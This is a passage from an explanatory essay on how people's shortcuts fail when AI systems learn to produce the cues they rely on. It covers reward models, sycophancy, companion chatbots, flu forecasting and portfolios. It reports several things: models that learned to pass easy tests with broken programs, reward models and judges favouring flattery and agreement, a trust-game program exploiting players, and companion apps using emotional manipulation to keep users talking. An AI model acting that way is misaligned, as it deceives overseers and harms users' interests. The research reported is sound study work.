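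On average, people slightly disliked these traits in the rewritten pairs, with a correlation of -0.12 between a trait and their choices. For the reward models, the correlation was +0.36, even though they had trained on human preferences. In a sample of that training data, when just one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer only 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may often come with expertise, so a reward model may learn to favour the jargon when people had preferred the expertise. Unlike the invented reward model for kettles, which overrated a cue that shoppers followed, these models favoured some traits that people did not.

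Lists were different because people liked them too. Reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases. Many readers may find lists easier to use, in which case their preference is a matter of taste and not a failing cue.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation between whether people chose an answer and its sentiment (0.017) or markers of politeness (-0.007). In those data, a pleasant tone doesn't seem to win people over by itself, although it might still matter in combination with other features.

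These studies measured reward models and preference data, so they don't show how often today's chatbots give in to a user's mistake. A developer can combine a flawed reward model with other rewards that limit its effect, as OpenAI had done before April 2025. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which sycophancy persisted even in the most advanced systems. The problem has therefore outlasted the GPT-4o update, but its extent in everyday use is much less certain than in reward models.

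### Which remedies give raters something better to go on

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had already been trained and screened, and they had a financial incentive to be right. More time would probably have helped more than better raters. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Someone who has read the passage doesn't need to guess from an argument's style whether it is true. But a reward model may need tens of thousands of comparisons, and spending a quarter of an hour on each would be too expensive.

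Raters could also learn from results. Employers on Freelancer.com eventually saw whether the work was good, but a rater who never hears whether the answer she chose was right can't learn that confidence has stopped being a useful sign of a correct answer.

When a computer can check the answer, developers can do without raters' impressions. Rewarding correct answers raised correctness in Wen and colleagues' follow-up. But the check has to be thorough. When the same researchers automatically rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, the model produced programs that looked right but weren't. Passing two easy tests is only a cue that a program works, and a model can learn to pass them without writing a working program. Even a thorough check of the final answer doesn't test the accompanying explanation, which readers have to rely on when they can't run the check themselves. And no such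 check exists for much of what people ask chatbots, such as how to handle a quarrel with a sister.

Style corrections are meant to stop reward models from giving credit for traits like length. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer people had chosen was marked as better than a version of the rejected answer with more jargon, vagueness or another such trait. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general test of reward models did not drop. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The models had not favoured either trait more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

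A correction of this kind reduces the influence of a misleading cue, but it adds no information about which answer is true. It can also discard a useful cue, since some answers are long because they are complete. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a more selective method that sorts preference data by topic and identifies which traits people favour within each one. A developer might learn that raters favour numbered steps only in recipes, where they help, or that they favour them everywhere.

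Shapira and colleagues propose that developers subtract a penalty during training from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example with the biased raters, the penalty would be 0.41, exactly the advantage that agreement had, and the model would agree 20% of the time, the same as before training.

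Shapira and colleagues have not tested this penalty, although Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a similar one. To apply it, a developer has to know which of the users' beliefs are false and needs a program that detects when an answer endorses them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that neutral wording is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, in which case it would be exploiting the detector instead of the raters.

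In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that predicted which AI answers people would reward did no better when it was also given what those people said they valued in an answer. Their stated priorities may still be right, because a person may sincerely want accuracy but reward confidence when she can't tell whether an answer is accurate.

AI systems can also help raters judge answers, but the kind of help matters. If an AI reviewer writes a test that makes a program crash, the rater can run the test and see the crash, which gives her better evidence than she had before. If the reviewer only reports that the program looks fine, she is relying on the reviewer's opinion instead of the program's appearance, and that opinion may be a poor substitute. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models picked the more flattering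 answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have tried several kinds of AI help, including critiques, debates and automatic tests, but mostly not on subtle errors that mislead people. Wen's team tested one way of catching such errors without raters, a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of wrong answers. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the team's own RLHF-trained model.

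## Companionship with a chatbot built to seek a relationship

People use chatbots for company as well as for answers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly using general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person looking for company notices whether the other party is warm, pays attention to her and talks openly about itself, which are different cues from those a rater relies on when checking an answer.

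### What a friend's attention used to cost

Suppose a colleague remembers that a woman's mother had an operation on Tuesday, asks how it went and listens for half an hour. He could have spent that time on something else. If he then tells her about his own father's illness, he trusts her with something she could repeat. He is probably more likely than most people to lend her money or drive her to hospital, so his attention is a sign that he may help if she needs it later. It is a useful sign for the same reason that a tailored application was, because few people would go to the trouble for someone they didn't care about.

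Con artists and salespeople have always been able to fake warmth. It is hard to say how reliable warmth ever was as a sign of a good friend, because nobody kept records of friendships the way Freelancer.com kept records of jobs.

A chatbot gives up nothing by listening to someone, since it can talk to thousands of other people at the same time. If it mentions a sick father, that father doesn't exist. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition of companionship as a bond in which both sides support each other. It relaxes this definition for AI companions, so that the user's care only has to appear to benefit the AI.

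Chatbots outdo friends in some respects. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) points out that they are always available and reliably affirm what people feel without seeming to judge them. He argues that this strongly activates an innate system that makes people in distress look for someone protective. If he is right, people may still respond this way even when they know the companion is a program. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) recall that in the 1960s people confided in Eliza, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, as if it understood them.

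The comfort people get from talking to a chatbot is real and still has value, whether or not they wanted something more. It is harder for researchers to determine what people wanted than to test whether the conversations leave them less lonely or in better health.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between enjoying something, which they call "liking", and being driven to seek it out, which they call "wanting". The two usually go together, but a person may enjoy each evening on her phone a little less than the one before and still pick it up every night.

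A developer can easily confuse liking with wanting. A rating given right after a conversation mostly measures liking, and a return visit the next day may measure wanting, but neither shows whether the person is better off.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

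Everyone talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, but the researchers varied how much it sought a relationship. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers used pairs of warm and distant replies to train another list, called a steering vector, which they could add to or subtract from the model's own numbers partway through its processing. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, disclose things about itself and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal.

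They made five versions of the model by adding the whole vector, adding half of it, leaving it out, subtracting half or subtracting all of it. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but a user might have undone them by asking the model for a different manner. In simulated conversations where the user did this, models that followed written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

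The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions, which had the vector added, with the two cold versions, which had it subtracted. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | Over the four weeks |
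|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points, too small to tell from zero | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Fell for both, faster for warm |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only before and after |

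Only about half of the fall in the warm versions' engagement lead came from people tiring of them, with their ratings dropping by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

The half dose of relationship-seeking scored highest for engagement and attachment, and people liked the full dose less. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were generally more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.3, not far below the most appealing dose.

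The evidence that people came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they came to like it less. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, whereas in the first week "finished this week" meant only a break until Monday. People could have been sad about the ending without having grown dependent on the chatbot.

The researchers also used a measure that didn't rely on people describing their feelings. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose to do it. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate, single-session trial, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. But on average the warm versions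 got no more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest version got a surprising number.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend over the month. Liking and wanting rose together for 45% of people and fell together for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign that dependency may be forming. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one. The classification used the direction of each trend and not its size, so "dependency" is a strong word for some cases it could include, such as someone whose enjoyment barely fell.

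Warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). For emotional health, the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05), so the trial was large enough to detect even a modest effect.

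Both groups were talking to an AI, so that comparison shows only that warmth added nothing. To find out whether the conversations helped, the researchers compared the month-long group with the people who had one session, though this comparison wasn't randomised either. Those who had spent the month discussing personal matters were no better off emotionally, while those who had discussed policy were somewhat better off.

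### What first-session ratings would teach a model

Developers mostly train chatbots on judgments of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues infer that these judgments overstate how much people will later approve of relationship-seeking behaviour, because the warm versions' lead was largest in the first session.

The training formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Assume that a reward model's scores are proportional to the engagement ratings, and that a chatbot starts out equally likely to reply warmly or coldly. If training on first-session ratings makes it reply warmly 75% of the time, training equally hard on ratings from the twentieth session would bring it to about 60%. (The first triples the odds of a warm reply. The second has 4/11 of the lead to work with, so it multiplies the odds by 3 to the power 4/11, or about 1.5.)

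People still preferred warmth in the later ratings, so the early ratings overstated their preference but got its direction right, at least within the month. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have caught up after a little over two more weeks, but the trial doesn't show whether the trends would have continued.

The choice of what people rate may matter more than when they rate it. Training on helpfulness ratings would not have rewarded warmth in either the first session or the last, because the warm and cold versions scored the same. A developer who instead trained the model to bring people back would be rewarding wanting. This is realistic, since Knox and colleagues report that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Waiting a month to collect the data wouldn't help if people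 were still coming back to something they enjoyed less.

A more recent experiment more closely resembled how developers collect comparisons. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with three chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

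### Is it more than fading novelty?

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that new friends also become less exciting after a month, and that this doesn't make friendship a trick. But they argue that a healthy friendship deepens as the novelty fades and brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less and less understood and were no healthier at the end.

The first part of that answer now looks less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. Those who talked to an affirming or a neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood over time, even though the chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. The two studies used different schedules and measures, so it is hard to say why they disagree, but feeling less understood over time can't be a general effect of talking to a chatbot.

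Kirk's study found no health benefits from talking to the AI, but a few minutes a day with another person might not have helped either. Even at ten minutes a day, participants spent less than three and a half hours with the AI in total, and no group talked to humans. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller study that did include such a group. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners did.

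So a short daily exchange with a stranger can reduce loneliness, which makes it harder to attribute Kirk's result entirely to the small dose. The comparison is imperfect because, as De Freitas notes, the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. New students also have more to gain from a fellow student, who might introduce them to others, than most British adults would from a stranger.

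After the experiment ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine, ahead of those who had chatted with Sam. People in the study most wanted to continue what had helped them. Liking and wanting may diverge for some users even if most people still know what is good for them.

Kirk's participants were also paid to take part, and most had probably not been looking for a companion. People who choose one can become much more attached. De Freitas describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet.

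The model is another limitation. Steering required an open model, and Llama-3.1-70B was much smaller than the leading systems even when the trial ran in 2025. A better model might hold people's interest for longer or give more useful support. However, one obvious improvement, memory of earlier conversations, did not make people find the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, though they clearly noticed it.

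Turning up the steering vector made the model warmer, but in automated tests it also made the model agree with users far more often. Some of what people liked in the warm versions may therefore have been the agreement, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of warmth.

### Relief after a chat and loneliness after a year

Several studies have found that companion chatbots ease loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues had people use a chatbot daily for a week and measured their loneliness before and after each conversation. Participants were less lonely afterwards, but the drop shrank over the week. Loneliness also declined in a control group, perhaps because people experienced the daily check-ins as caring. In the same series of studies, talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a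 human stranger and more than watching YouTube. In a later review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

He also cites a six-week study of college students in which a wellness chatbot improved wellbeing and made students feel more connected to their university. The comparison group got no app, so some of the benefit may have come from just having something to do. In another study he cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Such reports don't establish what would have happened without the app, but if even some of them are accurate, the benefit is large and would be hard to see in an average over the general population.

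The year-long studies are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. The more intensively people had used chatbots at the start, the more they later used them for companionship and confided in them. Those more involved at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

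The effect by this route was very small. A person whose involvement was one standard deviation higher would be expected to have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all in the second survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for those reasons. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't return, which could have biased the result in either direction.

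In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to try to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant decline, but feeling disconnected did predict more chatbot use later. The broader measure therefore gives more support to the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots than to the reverse, though Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

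Ibrahim and colleagues provide better evidence that a chatbot can change how people see their friends, because they assigned the chatbots at random. After three weeks, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the lower satisfaction. Friends may have looked less understanding next to the chatbot, much as a sum of money looked smaller in the gambling experiments after people had seen larger ones. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory.

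Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. They reported feeling better, learning social skills and gaining the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. But they also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it left them less interested in dating people. A study this small can't show how common either experience is, but it does show that the same person may have good reasons to value a companion and to wish she used it less.

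Some apps deliberately make it harder to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation, such as telling users that the AI existed only for them. In an experiment, these tactics kept people talking longer. A friend's distress is normally a sign that he needs something, but these apps express distress when the user is about to stop using them. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student experiment, suspects that chatbots fail to reduce loneliness because they give people no chance to support someone in return. An app that appears to need its users could make them feel that they are supporting someone, even though there is no one for them to support.

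Evidence is scarcest for the people with the most to gain. Dunn, the senior author of the student experiment, suggests that companions could be valuable for isolated people such as some elderly adults. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Those users may have been struggling before they started. To test whether companions lower wellbeing, a trial could randomly assign isolated people a chatbot, a human to write to or neither, and follow them for a year.

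## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all five cases, people relied on a shortcut that worked because of some regularity in their surroundings, and then that regularity changed. The last column of the table assumes that a developer trained a system on choices made before the change and never updated it.

| Case | Regularity behind the shortcut | What changed it | Feedback | Adjustment | What the system would do |
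|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market games | One way of using the cues earned the most | Experimenters changed the payoffs | After every choice | Slow; most players kept their old strategy | Keep using the old strategy |
| Risk and delay | Remembered sums resembled those on offer; promises failed at a familiar rate | Experimenters showed other sums; adults broke promises | Little or none | Choices shifted within a session | Take too much or too little risk; wait too long or not long enough |
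| Job applications | Able workers took more trouble over letters | Applicants used language models | Late, and only about workers they hired | Partial within a month, still incomplete after a year | Favour AI-written letters |
| Ratings of AI answers | Fluent, confident writers more often knew their subject | Developers trained models to win approval | Rare for paid raters | None visible; raters approved more wrong answers | Reward answers that sound right |
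| Companionship | People who gave attention were more likely to help | Chatbots gave attention at no cost | Quick about mood, slow about health and friendships | Preference for warmth shrank over four weeks | Offer more warmth than people later want |

People adjusted too little in some cases and perhaps too readily in others. Players in the stock-market games kept a strategy that had stopped paying well, so a developer who took their steady choices as a sign that nothing had changed would be wrong. In the gambling experiments, people's choices changed as soon as the sums did, but they may have used the same rule throughout, comparing each sum with others they had seen. A developer could mistake those changed choices for new tastes.

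Fast feedback didn't guarantee fast adjustment either. Employers waited much longer than the players to learn how a choice had turned out, yet they adjusted more quickly, probably because they could see everyone's letters improving.

People can also learn a regularity without any feedback on their choices. Hertwig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put prices on gambles, each with a stated prize and chance of winning. For some people, bigger prizes came with smaller chances, and for others, with bigger chances. Later they chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose chance of winning was hidden. When the prize was large, people took the gamble about three times in five if large prizes had previously come with good chances, and about one time in five if they had come with poor ones. But these people had seen prizes and chances together many times, while a rater seldom gets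 to see whether a confident answer is true.

### Who gains when the shortcut fails

The changes also differ in whether anyone gains when a heuristic fails. Nobody gained from the players' mistakes in the stock-market games. The experimenters changed the payoffs and then kept them fixed, so a player who worked out the new market could rely on what she had learned.

The freelancers had something to gain, but most presumably wanted the job and did not want to make letters useless to employers. When many people use AI for their own ends, they can ruin a cue without any of them intending to. A seller in the same market who orders AI-written reviews does intend to mislead. Applicants' behaviour also depends on how employers respond. If employers switch from letters to reputation scores, applicants have less reason to polish their letters and more reason to inflate their scores, so employers may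 have to adjust again.

It is harder for people to protect themselves from a system trained on their responses. The program in the two-square game had learned when players would miss a reward, and the chatbots in the reading task had learned which arguments persuaded a reward model used in place of people. If people change the rule they use to choose and the developer keeps training on their responses, the system can learn whatever works on the new rule. This can happen without anyone intending it; OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings to make it more helpful.

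Such a system works against the chooser only where its reward differs from her goal. Only one of the two programs in the trust game exploited players. Companion chatbots also vary in whether they are optimised on users' responses. Kirk and colleagues set the warmth in their trial by hand, but a company that trains a companion to bring users back is optimising it on their responses.

### Sterelny's argument

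Kim Sterelny's objection to simple heuristics is about this kind of opponent. He argued in 2003 that the environments where simple heuristics do well "rarely involve competitive, interacting, responsive aspects". He wanted to see them tested on harder problems, such as judging whether someone is lying or will be a reliable partner. A liar who knows which signs of honesty listeners look for can fake them, whereas a ball's path doesn't depend on the rule of thumb a fielder uses to catch it.

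The trust game is close to the test he asked for, and the program learned to look like a reliable partner, as he would have expected. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen concludes more generally that because people are limited, they have to take shortcuts and trust one another, so their reasoning can never be completely secure.

Hertwig and colleagues answer Sterelny with a computer tournament that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig published in 2020. Ten strategies played one another in randomly drawn games across 969 environments, some competitive and some cooperative. In each game, two players chose an action at the same time, and their combined choices determined what each earned.

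A strategy called Level-1 picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. Suppose one action yields 9, 0 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, and another always yields 4. The averages are 3 and 4, so Level-1 picks the second. Level-1 ignores the opponent's payoffs, yet it did better overall than the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. It also did better when each strategy faced the opponent it did worst against.

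This is good evidence that simple rules can survive competition, but it doesn't answer Sterelny's point about liars. A Level-1 player looks only at her own payoffs, which her opponent can't falsify. The researchers hid up to 80% of the payoffs in some environments, but missing payoffs are less dangerous than false ones. Each game was also a single encounter, so no opponent could learn a player's habits and exploit them.

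Competition can even make the size of a reward a reliable cue to the chance of getting it. Hertwig and colleagues explain why large rewards tend to be unlikely by comparing people to animals that spread out over feeding grounds. If two grounds have the same number of food items but the items in one are twice as large, that ground attracts twice as many competitors, so each competitor's chance of getting an item is half as high. A person who knows only that a ticket costs £2 and could win her £98 can estimate the chance of winning as 2 / (2 + 98), or 2%. The estimate is less trustworthy in a new market, where competitors haven't yet had time to spread out.

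Hertwig and colleagues conclude that researchers need theories of what produces a regularity, because nobody can tell from a list of regularities when one will disappear. Tailored letters stayed somewhat informative because they took effort to write, even though applicants were competing for jobs. Sterelny's argument therefore needs a qualification, which is that a heuristic can work among people with reasons to deceive as long as they would lose more by faking the cue than they would gain.

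In *Cognitive Load and Human Decision* (2007), Sterelny argues that natural selection can prepare people only for problems whose demands stay stable over evolutionary time. He thinks people can still cope with other problems by relying on what others teach them and on information stored in their surroundings. A reputation score on a freelance site is an example of such information.

### Why simple rules often survive change

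There is also strong evidence in favour of simple rules. Suppose a forecaster fits the same kind of model to many different samples of data. Its average squared error on new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions scatter from one sample to the next. Noise is the error nobody could have predicted. A complicated model usually has less bias but more variance, because it also fits random quirks of its sample. A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, so it can predict better than a complicated model even if it is somewhat biased.

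The best-known example is the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the available investments. The economist Harry Markowitz's method finds the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk, but it needs estimates of both. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 such models on seven datasets, and none consistently beat equal shares.

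*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft of their paper, explains why with an example. Two investments both return 8% a year on average, are equally risky and move almost exactly together, so an investor should put half her money in each. If she overestimates one return by a percentage point, under Markowitz's method she would put 635% of her money into that investment and bet 535% against the other.

The draft measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, where a higher number is better. The ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary.

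| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Markowitz's method, with hindsight | Markowitz's method, on new data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | -0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and valuation | 0.536 | -0.003 | 0.175 |

The optimised portfolios did far better on the data used to choose them, but they lost the whole advantage on new data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that an investor with 25 assets would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data before Markowitz's basic method could be expected to perform better.

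Later work has disputed this. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins reports that Kritzman and colleagues blamed the optimised portfolios' poor results on estimating future returns from only the last five or ten years. In February 2009, that would have meant expecting stocks to lose more than 5% a year, which no sensible investor would have assumed. With longer records, or even just plausible guesses, their optimised portfolios beat equal shares. Collins also cites a study that attributes most such wins to selective testing, and concludes that neither side has clearly proved its case. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and still call equal shares "a challenging benchmark". In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou show mathematically that the usual estimated strategies fall short when there are many assets and little data,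 but that an investor with few assets can do better by combining those strategies with equal shares.

The second example is closer to preference learning because the system learned from what people did. Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Google's researchers chose 45 queries out of 50 million, and in an early test the estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official figures. The model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google made it more complicated, and between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Google shut it down in 2015.

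In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's flu model with a rule that uses only one number. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu this week will equal the most recent share reported. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's model by 0.38. With the official figures as first published, before corrections, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The team, which includes Gigerenzer, argues that simple rules do well in unstable conditions because they rely less on past data. Google's model, for example, had learned that flu comes in winter, but swine flu spread in summer.

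Repeating last week's figure can't predict an outbreak that hasn't yet shown up in that figure, so this rule would have been a poor substitute for some of what people wanted from Flu Trends. But its forecasts were clearly more accurate on average than those of Flu Trends.

### When someone manufactures the cue

Katsikopoulos and colleagues mention another likely reason for Google's errors. News reports about flu made healthy people curious, and their searches looked like those of sick people. Searches became a less reliable sign of illness, much as tailored letters became a less reliable sign of ability.

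The simple rule avoided this problem because it used a different cue, doctors' reports, which arrived every week and didn't change when curious people searched. A regression that used the same reports and re-estimated its two numbers every week did about as well as the simple rule, and slightly better on the first-published figures. Much of the simple rule's advantage therefore seems to have come from fresh data closely tied to what it was predicting, which a shopper with only review counts doesn't have.

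Low variance makes a rule less sensitive to accidents in a sample, but it doesn't help when a cue is forged. Forgery changes the relationship that the rule depends on, which increases the rule's bias. If review counts stop indicating quality, a shopper who follows them will keep making the same kind of mistake, even if her rule required her to estimate very little.

The number of cues may matter more. Suppose there are three independent cues to which kettle is better, each right 75% of the time. A shopper who uses one cue is right 75% of the time, and one who follows the majority of the three is right 84% of the time. If sellers make the first shopper's cue worthless, her accuracy drops to 50%, while the second shopper's drops only to 75%. Counting cues without weighting them is also a simple heuristic, so the second shopper is protected because sellers have more cues to fake. If one language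 model can write the reviews, the product description and the seller's replies, all three cues may fail together, leaving both shoppers with a 50% chance of being right.

Equal-share investing needs no forecasts, but it depends on which investments are on the list. If a company adds three of its own funds to a list of two, anyone who divides their money equally would put 60% of it into that company's funds, even if the company misstates no figures. Real investors would probably be less exposed, since DeMiguel and colleagues cite evidence that people use only a few of the funds they are offered and divide their money evenly among those.

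A system closely fitted to a person's preferences is not necessarily safer than that person, because a forged cue can mislead both. The system may also have weaknesses of its own, as did the reward models that scored jargon too highly.

### The same diagnosis for online platforms

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) applies a similar argument to the programs that choose what people see on social media. These programs learn to predict clicks, views and shares, which their developers treat as signs of what users want. "Functional misalignment" is Lerman's term for the mismatch between predicting this behaviour well and serving the goals behind it.

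She attributes the mismatch to three mechanisms. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so they dominate what the program learns. The program then shows people more of what they reacted to, which produces more such reactions to learn from. Small effects can add up across millions of users to problems such as political hostility.

One of Lerman's examples is the evolved heuristic of paying attention to successful, admired people and copying them, which was a quick way to learn useful skills in ancestral groups. On a platform, the same tendency draws teenagers to images of idealised bodies, and the program then shows them more. Lerman suggests that this contributes to eating disorders. Her evolutionary explanation has the same weaknesses as others of its kind. She also acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether social media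 harms mental health at all.

Her paper is an argument that draws on earlier studies. The most useful here is MusicLab, an experiment in which listeners chose among songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but which songs these were varied widely between identical versions of the site. Song quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of popularity.

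Unlike in most of the five cases, the cue in MusicLab got worse without a forger or new technology. The site ranked songs by downloads, and this made downloads a worse cue to quality. A shopping assistant could do the same by recommending the kettle with the most reviews, which would then sell more and collect even more reviews.

Platforms provide weaker evidence that a cue failed. Lerman cites research in which ranking for engagement amplified divisive posts and left users less satisfied, so clicks can be a poor measure of what people want. But someone who clicks on an infuriating post may not be using it to judge anything. Her quick reaction may conflict with what she would want on reflection, which is a different problem from fake reviews.

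### When a heuristic is likely to fail

A heuristic can fail even when nobody fakes the cue it relies on, as happened in the stock-market games. But the cases suggest that a cue is especially likely to become unreliable when someone can easily produce it without the thing it used to indicate, and gains by doing so. The risk is higher still if a system keeps training on people's responses, because when people switch to a new cue, the system can learn to produce that one too. A cue that poor options show more than good ones also does more harm than one that all options show equally.

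People seem to keep using a failing cue for longer when results arrive late or never, or are disappointing but tolerable, because they have less chance to notice the failure. They also need a better cue to switch to. Employers could use work histories, but raters mostly had no better alternative.

Five cases can't establish these conditions. They are here because researchers had found something interesting in them, and a cue that still worked after language models arrived would have attracted less attention. The cases also differ in too many ways. Employers had more at stake than the players in the stock-market games, and they also read the news and faced a different kind of change, so nobody can say which of these differences made them adjust faster. With so many conditions and so few cases, the list could easily be overfitted. A fairer test would pick several dozen cues in advance, predict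 which ones AI will make unreliable, and measure them again a few years later.

The condition about cheap imitation has the best support, because Galdin and Silbert measured how well letters predicted good work and how much employers relied on them, both before and after AI made letters easy to tailor. The evidence is weakest for the condition about having a better cue to turn to, because it comes mainly from comparing those employers with 35 people reading under time pressure.

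## Whether the alignment target depends on an environment

The argument about failing cues assumes that people still want the same thing after their environment changes, as the shopper and the players in the stock-market games did. If that is generally true, the change affects only how they can get it, and an AI system should keep serving their goal when the heuristic fails.

But goals may also depend on the setting where people acquired them, and some philosophers doubt that a goal is worth serving just because people have it. Even if goals stay fixed, a developer still has to find out what they are.

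### Two readings of the same employer

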